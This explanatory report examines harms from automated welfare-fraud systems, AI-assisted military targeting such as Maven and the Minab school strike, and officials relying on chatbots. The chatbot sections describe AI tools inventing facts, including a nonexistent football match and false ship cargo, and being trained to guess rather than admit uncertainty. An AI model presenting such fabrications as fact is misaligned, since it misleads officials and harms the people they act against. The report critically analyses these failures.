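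These were weak grounds for suspicion, but SyRI's scores did not lead directly to debts. Analysts looked for false positives among the people above the threshold, and a local team then checked the remaining names against newer data. SyRI led to no enforcement in the five projects that used it after it gained a legal basis in 2014. It still intruded on the privacy of everyone whose records it combined, but with two checks on its scores, it did much less financial damage than MiDAS, which often had none.

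### How errors became ruinous debts

In each scandal, the people accused had to prove their innocence, often with documents they no longer had. Robodebt covered benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Someone who got a letter in 2016 might need payslips from a casual job five years earlier. The scheme should have excluded some vulnerable people or given them extra help, but Community Legal Centres Australia reports that the vulnerability markers on their files often lapsed.

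Many people in Michigan never had a realistic chance to reply. The agency posted questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, and sent others to old addresses. Mendyk had moved before hers arrived, and the agency seized her tax refunds and part of her wages. She says she found out only when she applied for benefits again in 2017. The claimants were not always blameless. Mendyk admitted reporting the wrong earnings, although she said it was a mistake, and Patti Jo Cahoo admitted deleting emails from the agency. But MiDAS treated a missed email as conclusive proof of fraud, even though missing an email is not evidence of fraud.

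Even people who replied on time could have money taken from them. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how this happened to Grant Bauserman. In December 2014 the agency told him that he owed $19,910. He appealed within the deadline, but his case went back and forth between offices, and the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. It did not read what he had sent until September, when it found that he had been entitled to his benefits all along. The agency returned the money, but a person who needs a refund to pay rent may lose their home before it arrives. Australia's royal commission recommended that staff stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it.

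The penalties could be far larger than the original error. The Michigan agency charged Cahoo a $28,380 penalty on top of repayment of $7,095 in benefits. She filed for bankruptcy. If the agency had treated the payments as an honest mistake, it would have asked for only the $7,095.

### Would better software have prevented the harm?

Better software would have made little difference to Robodebt, because no program can tell from an annual total when a person earned the money. An annual income of A$26,000 fits a person who earned A$1,000 every fortnight as well as one who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. The government needed payslips or bank records, and it could have used the mismatch as a reason to ask employers for them.

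Better software would have prevented some of the false accusations in Michigan. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a data-import fault, so MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. But no one can tell from wage records alone whether someone lied or misunderstood a form. In 15% of the reversals that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency analysed, staff changed the decision after reaching the claimant and getting new information, so calling those claimants earlier would have helped more than improving the algorithm.

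In the Dutch case, by contrast, a more accurate model might have found even more parents with mistakes in their paperwork, and the all-or-nothing approach would have ruined them too. A less discriminatory model would have spread the investigations more fairly, which matters a great deal to the migrant families who faced most of them. But it would not have reduced the debt of any parent whom officials caught in a small mistake, whereas changing the law would have.

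The software still mattered because automation made it easier to accuse people. Before MiDAS, Michigan's staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties too harsh. The consultants who recommended human review also wanted the agency to reverse that culture, and they advised it to spread earnings evenly when it had no better information. Once the decision was automatic, staff reluctance no longer limited the number of accusations. The computer alone decided more than 40,000 of the cases in the full review, each of which would otherwise have required an employee to accuse someone of fraud.

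### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Later disputes have often been about who gets investigated. Rotterdam suspended a welfare fraud model after journalists reported in 2023 that it was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. In France, campaigners have taken the national welfare authority to court over an algorithm that they say discriminates against people with low incomes and people with disabilities. Amsterdam tried to prevent such bias before putting a model into regular use. The Pulitzer Center republished a detailed investigation of that attempt.

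The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model would score each new welfare application and send the riskiest to investigators, a choice caseworkers had made until then. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, and officials hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of the applications with errors. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the system could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection by catching mistakes before the city paid out money it would later have to reclaim.

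Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and previous benefit claims. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, and they trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, an AI researcher at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that if caseworkers had more often been wrong about one ethnic group in those investigations, the model could learn to repeat their mistakes.

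The city defined fairness as wrongly flagging people from different groups at similar rates. The first version failed this test in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, although it did not use nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then tested its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. They were also biased, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

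The developers tried to correct the model by giving less weight in training to past cases of non-Western applicants who had made significant errors, and more weight to those of Western applicants who had. In tests on existing data, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were then equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The city then piloted the model on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). The correction relied on past investigations, and equal error rates among the people investigated did not guarantee equal rates among new applicants.

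The Smart Check case shows that a model may still be unfair even if its developers avoid obviously sensitive data and test for bias. It also shows the value of testing a model in a trial and being willing to reject it. Amsterdam dropped Smart Check after a pilot, whereas Australia kept Robodebt running for three years after serious criticism began.

The city's Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, would have objected even to an unbiased version. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. At a rate that low, even a good model can produce mostly false flags. The council's distrust seems common among people who depend on benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a right of appeal only slightly increased recipients' trust in AI welfare decisions.

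## How do errors in AI-assisted targeting lead to strikes on civilians?

A missile strike cannot be reversed the way a mistaken benefit cut sometimes can be, so any check that protects civilians has to happen before launch. In war, a false positive may begin when software misreads a video or when nobody corrects an old record. AI can also speed up the steps that follow, leaving people less time to notice the mistake.

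### How a building becomes a target

The US military's best-known AI program for targeting is Project Maven, which began in 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes its two main parts. One is computer vision software trained on huge amounts of drone footage to pick out people and vehicles. The other is the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, satellite pictures, radar and written intelligence on one screen. The data company Palantir built the system after Google left the project in 2018 over protests about its involvement.

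The military usually plans strikes on fixed sites in advance. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, describes the six phases of the official process. Commanders set their objectives. Analysts then develop targets by confirming what each site is and how people use it now, and they nominate some for attack. Planners work out which weapons would suit each target, the commander decides what to strike, and units plan and carry out the mission. Afterwards, analysts assess the result. Military lawyers check the targets throughout the process.

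Maven can help with most of this work. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and recommend munitions, and that it can cut planning from hours or days to minutes. Within the system, Anthropic's language model Claude scans and summarises documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, but The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest and does not create targets directly. Pentagon officials say that Maven never selects a target on its own and that human commanders decide on every strike.

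The software's suggestions depend on records of what each building is. The US military's official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its information by hand. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. An automated replacement is years late. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. An analyst can therefore know that a record is wrong while strike planners still rely on it.

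With moving targets, errors can begin with the camera footage. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi reports that Maven's software spotted a vehicle about 300 metres away that the soldiers watching had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but detecting a vehicle does not show who is inside. Better detection can put more civilians in danger if soldiers treat everything it finds near a raid as a threat.

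### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late November, according to the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Officials have described the inquiry to the press, many of them anonymously. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the account officials gave Bloomberg in September, which described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

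The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which was a lawful target. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off from the base, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. A sports field was added on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. The school had been online for years and appeared in Iranian business listings. But it was still fewer than 100 yards from the base, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), and the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as part of the military site.

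At least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the target database, according to The Decoder. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected the entry. An official told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets did not know it was a school (Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026)). Iran's navy had not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which may explain why the record received so little attention.

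The military reportedly used seven-year-old images. If so, even those were taken after the conversion, and a careful viewer could have seen the fence and the new entrances. Newer images would have helped only if someone had compared them with older ones and asked why the site had changed.

Commanders also had more general alerts that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the alerts were built into the platform where staff develop targets, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. No report suggests that the alerts identified this building as a school.

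The volume of targets made checking harder. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* notes that the military reportedly added hundreds of locations to its lists in the weeks before the attack, and that the military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If a proper check of one site took an analyst two hours, checking 1,000 sites would take 250 analysts a full eight-hour day. Software that drafts the list faster does not reduce this work unless it also does some of the checking.

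Military experts told Albergotti that human reviewers would normally recheck a target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looked odd, they could ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images. An optional step called target vetting tests the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target. The lawyers would not have caught the error if they relied on the same record as everyone else. A second check adds little if it depends on the same mistaken information as the first, as with the photo lineup that followed Robert Dillon's false face match.

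On the morning of the strike, teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to collect their children. One father picked up his son and heard the explosions ten minutes later, the Associated Press reports. Just Security describes three missile strikes, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had moved the pupils. The Associated Press could not determine how many munitions struck the school, and it is unclear whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles.

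The death toll varies by source. The most reliable count comes from Airwars, a London-based group that tracks civilian harm, because it identifies victims by name. It named 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff, and puts the total between 157 and 168, with another 95 to 111 injured. A UN mission also counted 157 deaths, while O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children and 14 adults. State media had earlier given 168 as the total, so the higher figure may come from mistaking that total for the number of children.

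Within a week, the military's initial assessments indicated that the US was responsible. Analysts would normally then examine all relevant imagery and intelligence, but as of early July nobody had ordered this review, Cohen reports. A US official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace it. The officer in charge of the inquiry submitted a report in April, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has held it since. President Trump has said he does not think the US carried out the attack. Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, later testified that the attack "correlated" with an American strike.

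### How far was AI to blame?

Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled and checked the target lists. They argue that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, notes that the internal inquiry reportedly called the misidentification a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime". Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Militaries have made similar errors without modern AI. In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map.

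Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That makes it harder to conclude that the software played no part in the error. If Maven took its information from the old record, it repeated a mistake that people had made. Just Security argues that such a recommendation can make an outdated label seem better supported by analysis than it is. An officer who sees a site on a ranked list may assume that somebody has checked it recently. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues more broadly that AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make decisions.

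Others attribute the strike to decisions by political leaders. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that it followed naturally from staff cuts and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. Hegseth had shrunk the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had told the Pentagon to create. Staff already knew that the military's no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and places of worship were out of date, but Wes Bryant, who worked at the center, says the cuts stopped its work on updating them.

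These explanations are compatible. If someone had corrected the record, the military would have removed the school from its target list, with or without Maven. With the bad record but no Maven, the military might still have hit the school, because the site was on a list that people had compiled over many years. But it would probably have struck fewer places on the first day, and reviewers might have had more time for each. The bad record was therefore the more direct cause. AI most plausibly contributed by increasing the pace, and perhaps by making the target look better supported than it was. Only the unpublished inquiry could show how much AI contributed.

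Retired general David Petraeus says he believes a human made the final decision. That matters for legal responsibility but does little to explain what went wrong, because a person who approves a target based on a false record makes the same mistake as software that recommends it. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target. He also warned that when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence, a flaw in its design can cause outsized problems.

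Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence shows that the US failed to take all feasible precautions, as the laws of war require. Just Security agrees that the failure to check was probably a violation. But it doubts that the strike was a war crime, which would require intent and knowledge, because nobody in the chain appeared to know the building was a school. The UN mission has since said there are grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. CNN's report of ignored warnings strengthens the case against the commanders, although they could have known that the database was old without knowing that a particular building was full of children.

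### Changes to Maven after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more publicly available information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

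These checks might well have caught the error at Minab, where the signs of a school were public. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases. If an analyst removes a school from one target list and nobody changes the master record, the same false label can appear on the next list. More alerts may not help much either, since commanders reportedly bypassed the ones they had in February. The new alerts will protect civilians only if someone has to resolve them before a strike can go ahead.

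### Lavender and the bombing of Gaza

People had mislabelled the building in Minab, but Israel's Lavender system reportedly did the labelling itself, and its labels were for individual people. The journalist Yuval Abraham described the system in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

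According to the officers, the army approved the use of these lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 people listed, about 3,700 were listed wrongly. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. This check could catch a woman Lavender had flagged, since the armed groups' fighters were men, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a phone that a militant once used.

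The 90% figure also depended on who counted as a militant. One source said the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, some of whom were not fighters. When officers lowered the threshold, the list included more police and civil defence workers.

Errors by Lavender account for only part of the harm the officers described. They said the army often bombed suspected militants at home, at night, and that in the first weeks it permitted the killing of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Under that rule, a strike could kill a whole family even when Lavender had identified the man correctly. A perfectly accurate list would have spared people misidentified as militants and the relatives who died with them, but not the families of actual militants.

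The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The Guardian then reported on a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find unknown members of armed groups. The talk supports the claim that such tools existed, but not the details of how officers used them in Gaza.

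In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported figures from a classified Israeli intelligence database. As of May 2025, the database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, which was about 17% of the roughly 53,000 deaths that Gaza's health authorities had counted by then. The Israeli military said figures in the report were incorrect. Some of the other dead may have been fighters whom Israel could not name, and the totals do not separate Lavender's errors from deaths that commanders expected and accepted. The officers' estimate is still the only public one of Lavender's error rate.

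### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases cannot show whether AI makes strikes more dangerous overall. The Intercept and Airwars looked for a wider pattern in Somalia, where the US introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures.

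| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but much of the increase came from a larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 deaths reflect a rise of about a third in the average toll per strike.

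That rise does not show that Maven made the strikes less accurate, because the rules for strikes had also changed. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Looser rules could explain both the larger number of strikes and the higher toll from each. Some strikes in the earlier period also took place under the new rules, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the old rules from the new. Maven may have made matters worse, made no difference, or prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused.

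The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, according to The Intercept, and the military itself sometimes seems unsure. In February 2024, a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Weeks later, a senior US official praised the use of AI to identify targets in that series of strikes. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that Central Command later said it "did not know" whether it had used AI. A spokesperson for the US operation in Iraq told Airwars that there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting process. The military cannot learn whether AI improves targeting if it does not know which strikes used it.

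### Could AI make strikes safer?

People also kill civilians by mistake without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. Software can compare thousands of sites with recent satellite pictures and public maps much faster than analysts can, and it could have flagged the school in Minab for someone to check. Albergotti compares AI targeting to self-driving cars, whose rare fatal accidents get a lot of attention even if they crash less often than human drivers.

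The comparison with a safer car is reasonable for the error rate, but faster targeting can also lead a military to strike far more places, while a safer car does not usually lead people to drive several times as much. The US hit about 13,000 targets in the first month of the Iran war, according to O'Connor. If AI halved the share of mistaken strikes but tripled the number of strikes, there would be 50% more mistakes. The quality of candidate targets may also fall as a campaign goes on. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the US had mostly exhausted its list of targets in Iran. When the obvious military sites are gone, a smaller share of the remaining candidates are probably real targets, so the same software will make more mistakes per target.

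Whether AI helps also depends on what militaries ask it to do. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up these errors. Militaries could instead ask for tools designed to challenge those assumptions, but Lewis says they rarely do.

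To test the case for AI, researchers would need to know whether AI contributed to each strike and at which step. They would also need an independent count of the civilians killed, and comparisons between strikes on similar targets under the same rules. The Pentagon already provides part of this information in its reports to Congress on civilian casualties. In the latest one, it accepts that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Adding a record of AI use to those reports would allow a much better comparison than the one in Somalia.

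Central Command could test its new checks more directly without striking anything. It could apply them to the Iran target list as it stood on 27 February 2026 and have analysts examine a random sample of sites using current imagery. The results would show how many civilian buildings the software found, how many it missed, how often it raised a false alarm, and whether it would have flagged the school.

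## What goes wrong when officials rely on chatbots for facts?

A chatbot can make up a fact, and an official who copies it into a report gives it the authority of police or military intelligence. This happened to a British police force in 2025 and, according to CNN, to the US military during the Iran war.

### How a language model produces a false fact

A chatbot runs on a *language model*, a program trained on a lot of text to predict which words come next. If a fact appears often in that text, such as the capital of France, the model's prediction is usually correct. If a fact is rare, the model may have learned only what an answer normally looks like. It may answer a question about a football club's last match in Britain with a plausible opponent, competition and date that don't belong together. Researchers call this a *hallucination*.

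The model could answer "I don't know," but training can discourage this. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, so guessing is always the better strategy. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and guessing would be better only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

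*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, cites research linking hallucination to training that encourages models to answer even when they are uncertain. It also notes that models fabricate more about things that were rare in their training text. This is a problem for officials, who often ask about things that very little text discusses, such as the cargo of a particular ship.

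Many chatbots now search the web or a database before they answer, so they rely less on what the model learned in training. They can still misread a document or combine several documents wrongly. Both the British police and the US military analyst used tools that drew on outside sources.

### Why false text is harder to screen than a false match

Police can reduce false face matches by raising the similarity score required for a match, but a chatbot usually gives its user only text, with no score. The underlying model calculates a probability for each possible next word, but that probability depends on the wording as well as the facts. A true statement can have a low probability because it can be phrased in many ways. An agency therefore has no simple setting for reducing false statements by accepting fewer answers.

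Chatbots are also harder to test than face matchers. A laboratory can run a face matcher on thousands of photographs of people whose identities it knows, but it cannot anticipate every question an analyst might type into a chatbot.

It is also easy to lose track of where a false statement came from. Detectives heard only that Kimberlee Williams had been "recognized" because somebody had left face recognition out of the account. A chatbot's role can be lost without anyone hiding it. If an officer pastes its answer into a report without a note, the next reader cannot distinguish it from something an informant or another police force said.

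### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, as Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command who had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. CNN's sources said the analyst entered the intelligence into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached the false conclusion about the cargo. They said the analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it (summarised in Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, 2026). *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship,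 CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says this format apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product.

Two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials began to "dig deeper" into the report only then, according to CNN's account, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes at length. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the military called off the operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but in CNN's text the analyst wrote the report. It is unclear what made officials re-examine it.

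The whole account rests on four anonymous sources. Other outlets repeated CNN's story without confirming it, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to tell what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have confused ordinary industrial parts with weapons components, or it may have invented the cargo. One source said the report "almost started a war". A boarding could have led to a confrontation with China, but nobody can know whether it would have.

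Three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate this incident and the Minab strike, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Their letter relies on press reports, so it does not corroborate CNN's account. But an inspector general with access to the original report and the chatbot's records could answer most of the open questions. The senators also want to know whether the military has kept other serious AI targeting failures from the public.

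CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military has no joint guidelines for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The Pentagon's AI strategy aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models, according to The Jerusalem Post. If one in ten of them asked a factual question each day and 1% of the answers were false, staff would receive 3,000 false answers a day. Most would do no harm, but the military would need a way to find the few that could.

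### The football match that never happened

In October 2025, a safety group advising Birmingham City Council decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should get no tickets for a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. This was much milder than an arrest, but the authorities imposed it on a whole group of people, who could not opt out. West Midlands Police pushed hardest for the ban. The force had first planned to let the fans attend, but changed its mind after Dutch police told it about disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before.

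The safety group made its decision on 16 October and, after heavy public criticism, met again on 24 October to reconsider. The police supplied a written report for the second meeting, which said that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United in November 2023, but that match never took place. Someone at the force told police inspectors that the claim came from a search using Microsoft's AI tool Copilot (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*).

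The police submitted the claim about the invented match eight days after the original ban, so it cannot have caused the ban. But other material from an AI search reached the safety group before the decision, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament. On 9 October the group's chair asked the police for clearer reasons to exclude the fans. A police commander replied the next day with a letter about the events in Amsterdam, and some of its questionable claims came from AI.

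It is hard to say how much those claims mattered. Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found that police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, though the commanders would have had them in mind. The police also had intelligence of a real threat, including a call for some local people to "arm themselves" before the match. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's advice. Officers expected trouble from Maccabi's fans and gave too much weight to claims that supported that expectation.

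Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report and attributed only one, the West Ham match, to Copilot. In several of the others, the report exaggerated or confused what Dutch sources had said. For example, it accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river. Dutch police said that one Maccabi fan had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam had also come from Copilot. The safety group could not tell which errors came from the chatbot and which from the officers.

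Even the chief constable, Craig Guildford, did not know where the West Ham match had come from. On 1 December he told the committee it came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said the force did not use AI and the source was a Google search. He corrected this in a letter six days later, eleven weeks after the report went to the safety group. The committee accepted that he had not intended to mislead it, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". Evidence from the force suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had told him about it at first. On 14 January the home secretary said she had no confidence in him, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). He has since left the post.

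Anyone with a list of past fixtures could have caught the error in a minute. But Cooke found that some of the material in the report had not gone through the force's intelligence department, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it.

### A use-of-force report in Chicago

Chatbots can also distort officers' accounts of their own actions. In a November 2025 opinion on immigration agents' use of force in Chicago, federal judge Sara Ellis described body camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to write the narrative for a report from a brief sentence about the encounter and several images. Ellis wrote that using ChatGPT might explain why agents' reports did not match the footage, but she did not trace any particular false statement to it.

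A use-of-force report is supposed to record what the agent saw and why force seemed necessary. One sentence and some pictures don't include the agent's reasons, so ChatGPT could only produce plausible ones. A false account is especially dangerous for the person the agent used force against, because prosecutors and judges may rely on it when there is no footage.

### How often current models state false facts

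Models have improved greatly on difficult factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests models on such questions across several professional fields and lets them decline to answer. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025), so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now leads with a score of 54.

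Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer wrong answers. Claude's score is only 46, which implies that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 10% unanswered or only partly answered. When it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about two times in three. Gemini does not get more questions right, so its higher score means that it answers at most about 14% wrongly.

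These questions are deliberately hard, and error rates on everyday questions should be much lower. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model answers correctly every time it is asked. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model did so for 92.4% of them. A single mistake is enough to fail a question, so the share of wrong answers could be well below 7.6%. If the exam asked each question ten times and the errors were random, an error rate of 0.8% per answer would produce about the same result.

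Progress has been slower on some kinds of fabrication. Programmers often use packages, which are ready-made bundles of code, and models sometimes recommend ones that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models with about 40,000 prompts each and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named were invented. The best result was almost the same as the best from 2024. None of the five is among the strongest models available now, so newer ones may do better.

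Chatbots also make mistakes about recent events, because reliable accounts may not exist yet. In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began routinely asking major chatbots about claims it was preparing to cover. It found 39 major errors in five months, including pictures and footage that chatbots wrongly placed in Iran or Israel. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. Full Fact chose claims that were already in dispute, so its count doesn't show how often chatbots are wrong in general. But police and intelligence analysts also work on disputed claims about recent events, and they may have to act before anyone publishes a correction.

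### Why capable models are still dangerous

A more capable model might well have avoided the West Ham error, but capability also makes readers more likely to accept a false statement. The military's AI tools could search public and classified sources, draw a conclusion and write it up in the proper format. The first reader might have rejected a cruder tool's report, but aircraft took off in response to this one.

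As models improve, their remaining errors will also likely be harder to notice. A strong model's wrong answer tends to fit everything else the reader knows, so the reader has to check the original source to find the mistake. The model can help by quoting the passage that supports each claim, but somebody still has to read the passage. In the Chinese ship case, the analyst had intelligence about the cargo manifest before the chatbot answered.

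## Why do officials act on outputs they should doubt?

The analyst in the Chinese ship case and the officer who sought a warrant for Robert Dillon both had other evidence to weigh against the machine's answer, but relied on that answer anyway. One common explanation is automation bias, which takes two forms. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on a wrong output, as when police arrest someone because of a false face match. In an *error of omission*, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. An officer who expects targeting software to warn about schools may stop looking for them and approve a strike on one because no warning appeared.

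In experiments, people have made both kinds of error, but they have also often rejected good advice from a machine. Psychology alone therefore doesn't explain why officials so often act on bad flags. Agencies also tend to make following the machine the easier and safer choice for their staff.

### Pilots who stopped checking their instruments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable, but not perfect. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer. The students who had only the flight instruments responded at a much higher rate than those with the computer.

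*Automation* compares performance on the same events with and without an aid, and concludes that the aid itself caused the omission errors. People who had to watch the instruments did not become complacent in the same way. But the aid modestly improved performance on events where it worked properly. An agency that buys such a system could therefore see its average results improve while its staff become worse at catching the system's failures.

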